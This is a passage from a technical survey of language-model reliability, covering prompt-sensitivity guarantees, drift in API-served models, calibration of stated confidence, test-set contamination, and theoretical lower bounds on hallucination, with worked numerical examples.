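The 0.6 depends on which wordings we count and how often each occurs. Paraphrases written by another language model may not represent what users type very well. Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording, and the share it gets right under at least one. Both shares depend heavily on the number of wordings tested. If we took two wordings of each kind in the example and sampled one answer to each, the chance that all four are right would be about 7%, and the chance that at least one is right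 would be 99.5%. Faghih and colleagues treat success on at least one wording as a sign of knowledge that the model fails to retrieve consistently, but lucky guesses also count as successes.

Rephrasing a question can reveal a model's errors even when nobody knows the correct answer, because if the model's output varies where the correct output doesn't, the two must differ. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this in a simplified case. It treats the correct output and the model's output as smooth numerical functions of the input, and makes small random changes to the input in directions that leave the correct output unchanged. The variance of the model's output divided by the variance of those changes is approximately ‖g‖² sin²θ, where g is the gradient of the model's function (the direction and rate of its steepest increase) and θ is the angle between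 g and the gradient of the correct function.

Zero variance does not imply that a model is correct. A model whose output is always 5 too high has exactly the right gradient, so its variance is zero. Similarly, a language model can repeat the same misconception however the question is worded.

A rephrasing must also carry the same information as the original. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, model a response as depending on a concept that the prompt describes more or less completely. They prove that uncertainty about the intended response falls as the prompt includes more relevant information. The proof unrealistically assumes that the model has perfectly learned how prompts, concepts and responses are related, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Adding a patient's age to a medical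 question should change the model's confidence, and averaging that change with the changes caused by rephrasing would count the effect of useful information as instability.

### Guarantees for a declared set of prompts

An operator who controls the prompt template can test several templates and state a guarantee for all that pass. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. The operator fixes a list of candidate prompts, a loss between 0 and 1 for each answer, a maximum acceptable risk α and a failure probability δ. The method runs each prompt on a validation set, computes an upper bound on its risk, and keeps the prompt if the bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the validation set, every prompt kept has a true risk of at most α.

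For an average error rate, the simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent cases is likely to stray from its true value. With 25 prompts, 2,000 validation questions and δ at 5%, we allow each bound a 0.2% chance of failing, so that the chance of any failure is at most 5%. Each bound is the observed error rate plus a margin equal to the square root of ln(25/0.05)/(2 × 2,000), which is 3.9 percentage points. To pass a 10% limit, a prompt needs an observed error rate below 6.1%. With only one prompt, the margin would be 2.7 points, so testing the other 24 adds only 1.2 points.

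Because all the bounds hold at the same time, the operator can use the same data to choose the most helpful prompt among those that passed. The chosen prompt's bound still holds, even if the operator tried ten prompts and kept the one that looked best. The risk can also be something other than an average. Zollo and colleagues describe a company that wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. It tests 25 prompts, made by combining five instructions with five example exchanges.

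The basic method requires validation questions drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions asked in use. Zollo and colleagues add that if the model is accessed through a provider's interface, it must also stay the same. The guarantee covers only the listed prompts, so changing even one word creates a new prompt that needs its own test.

Conformal answer sets can have a similar guarantee. Maximum-threshold calibration, applied to a list of prompts instead of configurations, gives at least 90% coverage under every prompt on the list. Users' own wordings are too varied to list, but an operator can calibrate on a random sample of them. By the rank proof, coverage is then 90% on average over wordings, though it may still be low for people who phrase things unusually.

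### Updates and fluctuations in served models

Most companies use models through a provider's API and don't control the number format, the hardware or, sometimes, the full prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 requests and flagged a change only when the difference was large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's usual fluctuations.

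They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, while those of the provider Fireworks averaged 2.2 a year. If changes arrive at a constant rate of 0.86 a year, there is about a 19% chance of at least one within three months of calibrating a threshold.

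No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two that Chauvin and colleagues contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes looks harmless, because the tokens' names changed but their probabilities didn't. A different response to "x" also doesn't show that coverage fell on anyone's questions. However, such a strict alarm will miss small changes.

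*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats monitoring as a test of the hypothesis that the model's parameters haven't changed. This is stricter than a coverage guarantee requires, because the parameters can change without making the scores worse. Passing the test also doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

Even an unchanged model can return different probabilities for identical requests. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can change the result. Successive requests may also run on different machines. GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the reply to the prompt "x" fluctuated around stable averages over two weeks.

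Like random sampling, such noise doesn't invalidate the rank proof if it affects calibration and later use in the same way. Calibrating overnight on a quiet server and then answering questions at peak hours might break this condition, so it is safer to spread calibration requests over a normal week. A correct answer whose score is close to the threshold can still be in the set on one request and missing on the next, which doesn't violate the guarantee.

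A score shift is much easier to repair than a change in the questions, because the correct answers to the calibration questions stay the same. The operator can run those questions through the new setup and compute a new threshold without collecting any labels. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with a single letter would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for a test of 100 exam questions. The single-letter test could trigger recalibration, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they reached through the gateway OpenRouter returned. Answers given between the change and the recalibration have no guarantee. Recalibration can also fail if the new version was trained on the calibration questions, because its scores on them will be better than on new questions and the threshold will be too low.

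## How sure models say they are, and test questions they may have seen

Many providers don't return log probabilities, so the easiest substitute is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The model generates this stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and we can only find out how reliable it is by comparing it with how often the model's answers are correct.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a stated confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6.

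| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Here it is 2.25/10 = 0.225. Lower values are better for both measures.

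A constant forecast of 0.6 for all ten answers would have a calibration error of zero, because six of the ten are correct, but it would be as uninformative as giving every patient in a clinic the same 30% risk. The Brier score reflects this by rising to 0.24. If a model states p for answers that are correct with probability q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the model states the true probability. The second is small only if the model's confidence separates answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong.

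Researchers often measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.71 for the ten answers in the table and 0.5 for the constant forecast.

Something close to the constant forecast occurs in practice. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests models on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, but the proof checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so a model could get the same calibration error by always stating a confidence near zero. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had a calibration error of 10.8%, and the checker accepted 18.1% of its proofs.

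### Eleven models and six question sets

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) followed a preregistered plan to test 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. Four were true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and reading questions from the SAT. In the fifth, HaluEval, the models rated answers they were given, about half of which were fabricated. The researchers designed the sixth, LifeEval.

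The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. Weighting each question set's published results by its number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% on the logic puzzles and got 36% right. On the SAT questions it stated an average of 79% and got 93% right. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence responds too little to difficulty. The extreme case would be a model that always stated 80%, however hard the question.

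Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so LifeEval varies the difficulty of a single task. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list the chance of dying within a year at every age. Suppose a woman has reached 80, and the chances are 6% at 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. The probability that she dies at 81 is 0.94 × 0.07, or 6.6%, because she must first survive age 80. Adding the probabilities for 80 and 82, calculated the same way, gives a 19.6% true probability that a guess of 81 is within one year. Every question therefore has a true probability to compare with the stated one, whereas an exam answer is only right or wrong.

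When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The average calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, and 0.150 for the six chat models.

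The models' guesses were about equally good. Averaged over the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses had a 53.8% chance of being close enough, and Claude Haiku 3's had 53.0%. The best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance. But Gemini's average confidence was 53.4%, while Haiku's was 79.8%.

### Models of late 2026

Newer models are not uniformly better calibrated, and some are now underconfident. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about land-use changes in four decades of satellite images. Some answers could be computed from recorded variables, while others required a map.

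| Model | Confidence, computed answers | Correct | Confidence, map answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 93.9% | 77% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that all eight models they tested were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated of their models on a text exam, was overconfident by 10 points on MMMU-Pro.

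In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were about 92% and 89%. An audit later found that the grading program had rejected some correct answers over formatting, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

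The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was much larger in a test on open mathematical problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10% would have scored. Its ranking of the conjectures was still useful, since it resolved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

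This gap shows miscalibration even though the model chose the problems. A calibrated model would resolve at least half of the problems to which it gives a probability of 50% or more, however it chose them. But because of this selection, nobody knows how well calibrated its lower probabilities are.

Choosing exam questions because models got them wrong can make those models look overconfident. Suppose a model is right on exactly 80% of the questions where it states 80% confidence. If an exam keeps only the ones it got wrong, the model will look 80 points overconfident. Question writers could submit a question to *Humanity's Last Exam* only if several leading models had failed on it. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam, calibration errors range from 20 to 89 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the most accurate model, with 54.8% of its answers correct, has an error of 39. The selection should matter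 less for newer models, which took no part in it, but they may share some errors with the older ones.

### What post-training does to calibration

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that pass a check. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models can sometimes judge whether their own answers are true. Their paper and OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can disturb calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) attributes this to a collapse of the output distribution, in which one answer gets nearly all the probability. In its comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to a question's wording than the base version.

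More recent work supports this for token probabilities, with complications. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, but that post-training could make them less well calibrated. Base models also became underconfident on maths questions when they reasoned before answering.

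*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through successive stages of post-training and found up to 13.7 times as many confident errors. This probably overstates the harm. If training pushes all of a model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, more of its answers will count as confident, whether they are right or wrong.

The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user.

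Stated confidence and token probabilities can differ in how well calibrated they are. Michael and colleagues compared the two in GPT-4o and two Llama models, and stated confidence usually had the lower calibration error. The comparison was somewhat unfair to token probabilities, because the models had often named their answer while reasoning, which pushes that answer's token probability towards one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the reverse on an exam in African languages, with a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal.

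Outsiders can rarely measure what post-training did to a leading commercial model, because its developer seldom releases the base version. Claude Opus 5.5's results on the satellite questions do show that a post-trained model can be underconfident. Restoring a base model's calibration would not guarantee true answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that, under certain assumptions, even a calibrated model must give some probability to false facts.

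### Recalibration

An operator can correct a model's confidence afterwards by fitting it to labelled answers. For the ten answers in the table, this replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4, which removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. For token probabilities, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a widely used method, which sets the softmax temperature to the value that best fits the probabilities to the labelled answers.

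Ten answers are far too few for a guarantee. Suppose the operator has 1,000 independent answers with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 800 are correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, the operator can be 95% sure that at least 76.1% of such answers are correct in the long run. This holds however the 0.9 is interpreted, but it applies only to average accuracy on later questions from the same source.

A correction fitted on one set of questions can fail on another, as the results of Michael and colleagues show. GPT-4o's average confidence was 93% on the trivia questions and 92% on the science questions, but it got 85% of the trivia and 97% of the science right. A correction fitted on the trivia would lower the model's confidence by eight points. On the science questions, this would reduce average confidence to 84% and increase the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 points to 13. No single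 correction works for both sets, because the model's stated confidence is nearly the same on both but its accuracy differs.

Verbal expressions of confidence have the same problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, matched phrases such as "it is likely" to the consistency of a model's repeated answers. They then used GPT-5's average consistency for each phrase to predict the consistency of new answers, with an average error of 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on other tasks. They measured consistency, not correctness, so a phrase could be even less reliable as a sign that an answer is true.

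A low overall calibration error can also hide a high error on one type of task. *GLiDE* (2026) reports an error of 2.0% for its model over all tasks, but 7.5% on knowledge questions. An operator whose users mostly ask knowledge questions should fit and test the correction on such questions.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data, often with their answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of the questions in a public test and gets 80% of new questions right. It will score 90% on the test. If it always states 90% confidence, it will look perfectly calibrated on the test but be overconfident by ten percentage points on new questions.

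Conformal prediction fails for the same reason, because new questions are not exchangeable with memorised ones. Suppose the model has memorised a share m of a large calibration set, and the correct answers to those questions all have scores below the threshold. If the target is 90% coverage, the 10% of misses all fall on the other questions, so coverage on new questions is about 1 − 0.1/(1 − m). That is 86% if the model has memorised 30% of the set and 80% if it has memorised half.

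Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by training small models on text with up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained on up to about 10 copies did little better than uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought scores back down to the level of uncontaminated models. Scores would probably fall less for a large model that can solve many such problems without having seen them.

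The models' probabilities changed well before their accuracy did. In almost all the models, a single copy of the test set in the training data made the reference solutions more probable than any amount of training on clean text was estimated to make them. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but nonconformity scores use probabilities, so contamination could distort a threshold even when accuracy looks normal.

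Outsiders usually can't check for contamination, because most companies don't publish their training data and light contamination leaves little trace in a model's outputs. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, one of which had test questions inserted into its training data. The methods almost perfectly identified MMLU questions that appeared at least 64 times in the training data, but did barely better than chance on questions that appeared once, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56.

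Wei and colleagues propose that developers add some test questions to the training data at known rates. The developer can then learn how the model's outputs differ on questions it has seen, and correct its test scores for the difference. As few as ten added questions can be enough to calibrate a simple detector, but only the developer can add them.

LifeEval is also vulnerable to contamination because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in 8,261 responses and judge whether it drew on specific values from the tables. Claude Sonnet 4 found strong evidence of this in 22% of all responses, but in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and 50% of GPT-o3's, the three best-calibrated models. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the 11 models tested, and it found strong evidence in only two of its own 751 responses.

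Both the overall overconfidence and the hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses without any such evidence. But this left just 35 to 45 responses for each of those three models, too few to show how well calibrated they would be without the tables. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 are more informative because 692 of its responses showed no evidence, and its calibration error on those was 0.037. The judge found strong evidence in only one of its responses. A model might still use the tables without mentioning them. Using them is also a legitimate way to estimate lifespans, though it won't help with questions that have no such table.

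### New and private questions

Models cannot have memorised the answers to newly written questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, which one of the researchers wrote without help from a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and one human volunteer scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6's calibration error was 0.069. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

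These results are good evidence that low calibration error doesn't require memorised answers. They are weaker evidence of how the same models would do in a particular service, because a quarter of the questions are unknowable by design, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, and few users ask anything similar. Private questions also become less private with use, because anyone testing a commercial model must send its provider the questions, though not the correct answers. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, but Scale Labs doesn't report results on it.

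An operator can deal with both memorised answers and unrepresentative questions by taking a random sample of its own recent traffic and paying people to check the answers. Choi and colleagues show how stated confidence can reduce the number of checks, even if it is badly calibrated. The operator sorts the answers into confidence bands, checks a random sample from each band, and weights each band's accuracy by its share of the answers. The resulting estimate of overall accuracy is unbiased because the sampling is random, even if stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

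With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 2.5 percentage points when the checks were divided among confidence bands in proportion to their size, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling by confidence needed roughly a fifth fewer checks for the same typical error.

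## Errors about facts that are rare in training data

Some facts appear once or never in a model's training text, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous. Patterns in other facts wouldn't help the model work out that date. Theorists have used the share of such facts to derive a minimum rate at which certain models must hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Because this is a lower limit on errors, it can't serve as a reliability guarantee. A model may also make mistakes about facts that its training text repeats many times.

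### Counting facts that appear once

Suppose a text mentions fact A four times, fact B three times, and facts C, D and E once each. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next mention will be of a new fact as the share of mentions whose fact appears only once, which here is three out of ten. This chance is called the missing mass, the total probability of everything that hasn't yet appeared. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method also works for answers sampled from a model.

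Like the rank proof, the estimate relies on exchangeability. Each of the ten mentions was equally likely to come last, and the last one was new if and only if its fact appears nowhere else among the ten. Three mentions meet this condition, so the chance that the tenth mention was new is three in ten. The estimate uses this as the chance that the eleventh will be new, and the difference between the two is negligible in a large sample.

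The estimate is a share of mentions. Three of the ten mentions are of facts that appear only once, so the estimate is 30%, not the 60% you would get by dividing by the five distinct facts. Ten mentions are far too few for a useful margin of error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a bound that, with a million independent mentions, gives 95% confidence that the missing mass is at most about half a percentage point below the estimate.

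### Why a calibrated model must make false statements

Kalai and Vempala use an unusual definition of calibration, which compares how often a model produces a statement with how often the statement occurs in the source of its training text. If we group statements by the probability the model assigns them, a calibrated model's probability in each group equals the average frequency of those statements in the source. A model can be calibrated in this sense even if its stated confidence is far too high, and it can also state its confidence accurately without being calibrated in this sense.

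The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, contain at most one fact each, and are all true.
- Among plausible statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.
- The model writes without a prompt.

If the missing mass is 30%, then 30% of new text from the source will state facts that the training data lack. A calibrated model matches the source's total probability in every group, so it must assign about 30% of its own probability to unseen statements. Averaging within a group can move some probability from unseen statements to seen ones, but the proof shows that this effect is small when no unseen statement is expected to be common. The training data also don't indicate which unseen statements are true.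 If one in 365 is true, then however the model divides the 30%, on average only 1/365 of it goes to true statements, and the rest, about 29.9% of the model's total probability, goes to false ones.

The theorem states that, with high probability, the hallucination rate is at least the share of mentions whose fact appears only once, minus the model's miscalibration and two error terms. One error term shrinks as the ratio of false to true statements grows, and the other shrinks as the training set grows. The bound subtracts miscalibration because a model can avoid false statements by repeating only its training facts. If those facts make up 70% of the source, giving them all the probability makes the model's miscalibration at least 30 percentage points, which reduces the bound to zero.

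Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. They describe an algorithm that picks a random unseen statement with probability equal to the Good–Turing estimate, and otherwise picks a random training fact. The algorithm is useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the estimate.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where and when. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so there is no statistical reason for it to get new sums wrong. Kalai and Vempala expect most books and articles to appear several times in training text. If so, hallucinated references must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

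### From producing statements to judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. A model's hallucination rate is at least about twice its error rate when it is used as a classifier of true and false statements. The classifier labels a statement true if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Its error rate is measured on a test in which half of the items are true statements drawn from the training source and half are drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods.

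To see why, suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the falsehoods. The model produces each of these with probability above 1/E, so it produces one of them at least 5% of the time. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects true statements that make up 20% of the source. A calibrated model assigns about 20% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. The true statements among these get at most 1/E each, which adds up to very little if falsehoods far outnumber truths, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In total, the model hallucinates at least about 25% of the time, twice the judge's error rate of 12.5%.

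This argument requires the model to be calibrated only at the cut-off 1/E. Ordinary pretraining should roughly achieve that, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off would improve the model's fit to the text. The result also applies to mistakes unrelated to rare facts. For example, a model that can't tell whether a letter count is right will also produce wrong counts.

Kalai and colleagues then add prompts and count "I don't know" as a valid response. In their setting, each training example contains either the one correct answer to its question or "I don't know", and the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. The bound starts from the share of training examples that are the only ones to answer their question. Adding "I don't know" examples lowers the bound because they count only towards the total. It doesn't remove the bound, because a calibrated model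 outputs "I don't know" about as often as the response appears in its training text, not necessarily whenever it lacks the answer.

Suppose 20% of the training examples about birthdays are the only ones that answer their question, and each question has 364 possible wrong dates. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the theorem gives a hallucination rate of at least 18.9%, with 99% probability. With a million examples the bound drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero and rules nothing out.

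### Large training sets

Kalai and Vempala's original bound can become empty for the opposite reason, a training set that is too large. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that without the assumption that unseen statements have the same expected frequency, the error term grows with the number of training documents, n. If K is the largest possible number of facts and U is the number of unseen statements, the bound is empty once n exceeds U/K − 1. With 365 unseen statements for every fact, that limit is only 364 documents. For statements with many details, such as citations, falsehoods may outnumber facts so heavily that no real training set reaches the limit.

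Das and Srivastava replace the missing mass with the innovation rate, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, every hallucination is an innovation. Any unseen statement is true with probability at most K/U, so a model that innovates at all hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, which is 99.7% in the example. If 30% of the model's output is new, then with 95% probability at least 28.4% of its output is false. This bound doesn't depend on n, so more training data help only if they make the model innovate less.

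They also convert this back into a bound based on missing mass, but it is far too weak to be useful because the conversion divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million possible facts and a missing mass of 30%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00003%, and even slight miscalibration reduces it to zero.

The innovation result also relies heavily on the assumption that new truths look just like new falsehoods. The framework counts a statement as true only if the source can produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be counted as hallucinating if it correctly worked out a sum that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Das and Srivastava tested a looser version on models that choose each word from the few words before it. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a human and four language models whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts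 judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about modern models, which can write an almost unlimited number of plausible reviews.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts about films appeared in the training data of similarly simple models. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. At the top of that range, the bound holds only because the models were badly calibrated. The experiment supports the prediction that hallucination increases with the share of facts that appear once, but that share is not a reliable forecast of the hallucination rate.

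### Three ways to avoid hallucination

The theorems are compatible with a deployed system that never invents facts. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise responds "I don't know". Real systems can give up calibration, retrieve documents or abstain, but each option has a drawback.

Users don't need an assistant to mention each fact as often as its training text does, so giving up this kind of calibration is not a loss in itself. The drawbacks depend on how a developer does it. Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times near the end of fine-tuning a T5-Small model. This made calibration worse but cut hallucinations by about 40%. However, accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, and they warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. In two GPT-2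 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

Retrieval can put a rare fact into the prompt so the model doesn't have to remember it. Das and Srivastava treat the model and its document collection as a single system, which can still hallucinate by producing statements found in neither the training data nor the collection. Retrieval also depends on the collection containing the answer, and some questions have no answer anywhere.

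Models often don't abstain when they should. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "don't know". The difference separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

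Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. The 27% doesn't prove that, since a signal that works well on average may be missing for exactly those questions. Their better evidence is that a small classifier trained on the activity of selected parts of the models made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often. The models therefore contained useful information that didn't affect their choice. In GPT-4o, confidence does affect the choice to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, even without a stated threshold. A system can also abstain when repeated answers disagree, and this method can support a proven limit on errors.

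### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly than GPT-5-mini did, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

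Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. A model that answers and is right with probability q then scores q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) points on average, which equals (q − t)/(1 − t). This is positive only if q is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is right with probability 0.8 gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is right with probability 0.7 loses an average of 0.2.

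*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA questions with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds. But at 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct, so the models were too confident to meet the stated threshold.

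This experiment changed only the instructions, not the training. An earlier attempt to train a model with such penalties had failed because the model abstained equally often regardless of the stated target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method samples several responses to each question, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the effect of the penalty's size. For example, if half the responses are right and half are wrong, the scaled rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

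He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, so that large penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that penalties in training can change behaviour, and it counts against the objection that a single model is too limited to learn many levels of caution. The model still missed the 90% target by nine points, so the method doesn't guarantee the requested accuracy.

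There is less evidence for the wider claim that new scoring rules on public leaderboards would lead developers to build more cautious models. A single threshold also can't suit every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about a lift's capacity, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" doesn't account for such differences in harm.

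### What outsiders cannot measure

Without the training text, nobody can count how many facts appear in it only once or check whether a statement is new. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this text is rarely available for commercial models, which is why they experimented on toy models. Counting mentions on the public web is a poor substitute because outsiders don't know which pages a developer kept or what other text it added.

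Even the full training text may give a misleading count, because developers often remove duplicates and Good–Turing estimation needs the original draws. If we kept only one mention of each fact in the example of ten, five mentions would remain, and the estimated missing mass would rise from 30% to 100% even though the source had not changed.

Outsiders also can't measure how similar a question is to the training text. Das and Srivastava suggest comparing embeddings and counting a statement as new only if its similarity to every training statement is below 0.95, which again requires the training statements. Checking a random sample of answers still gives the overall error rate, but it doesn't show which errors come from rare facts.

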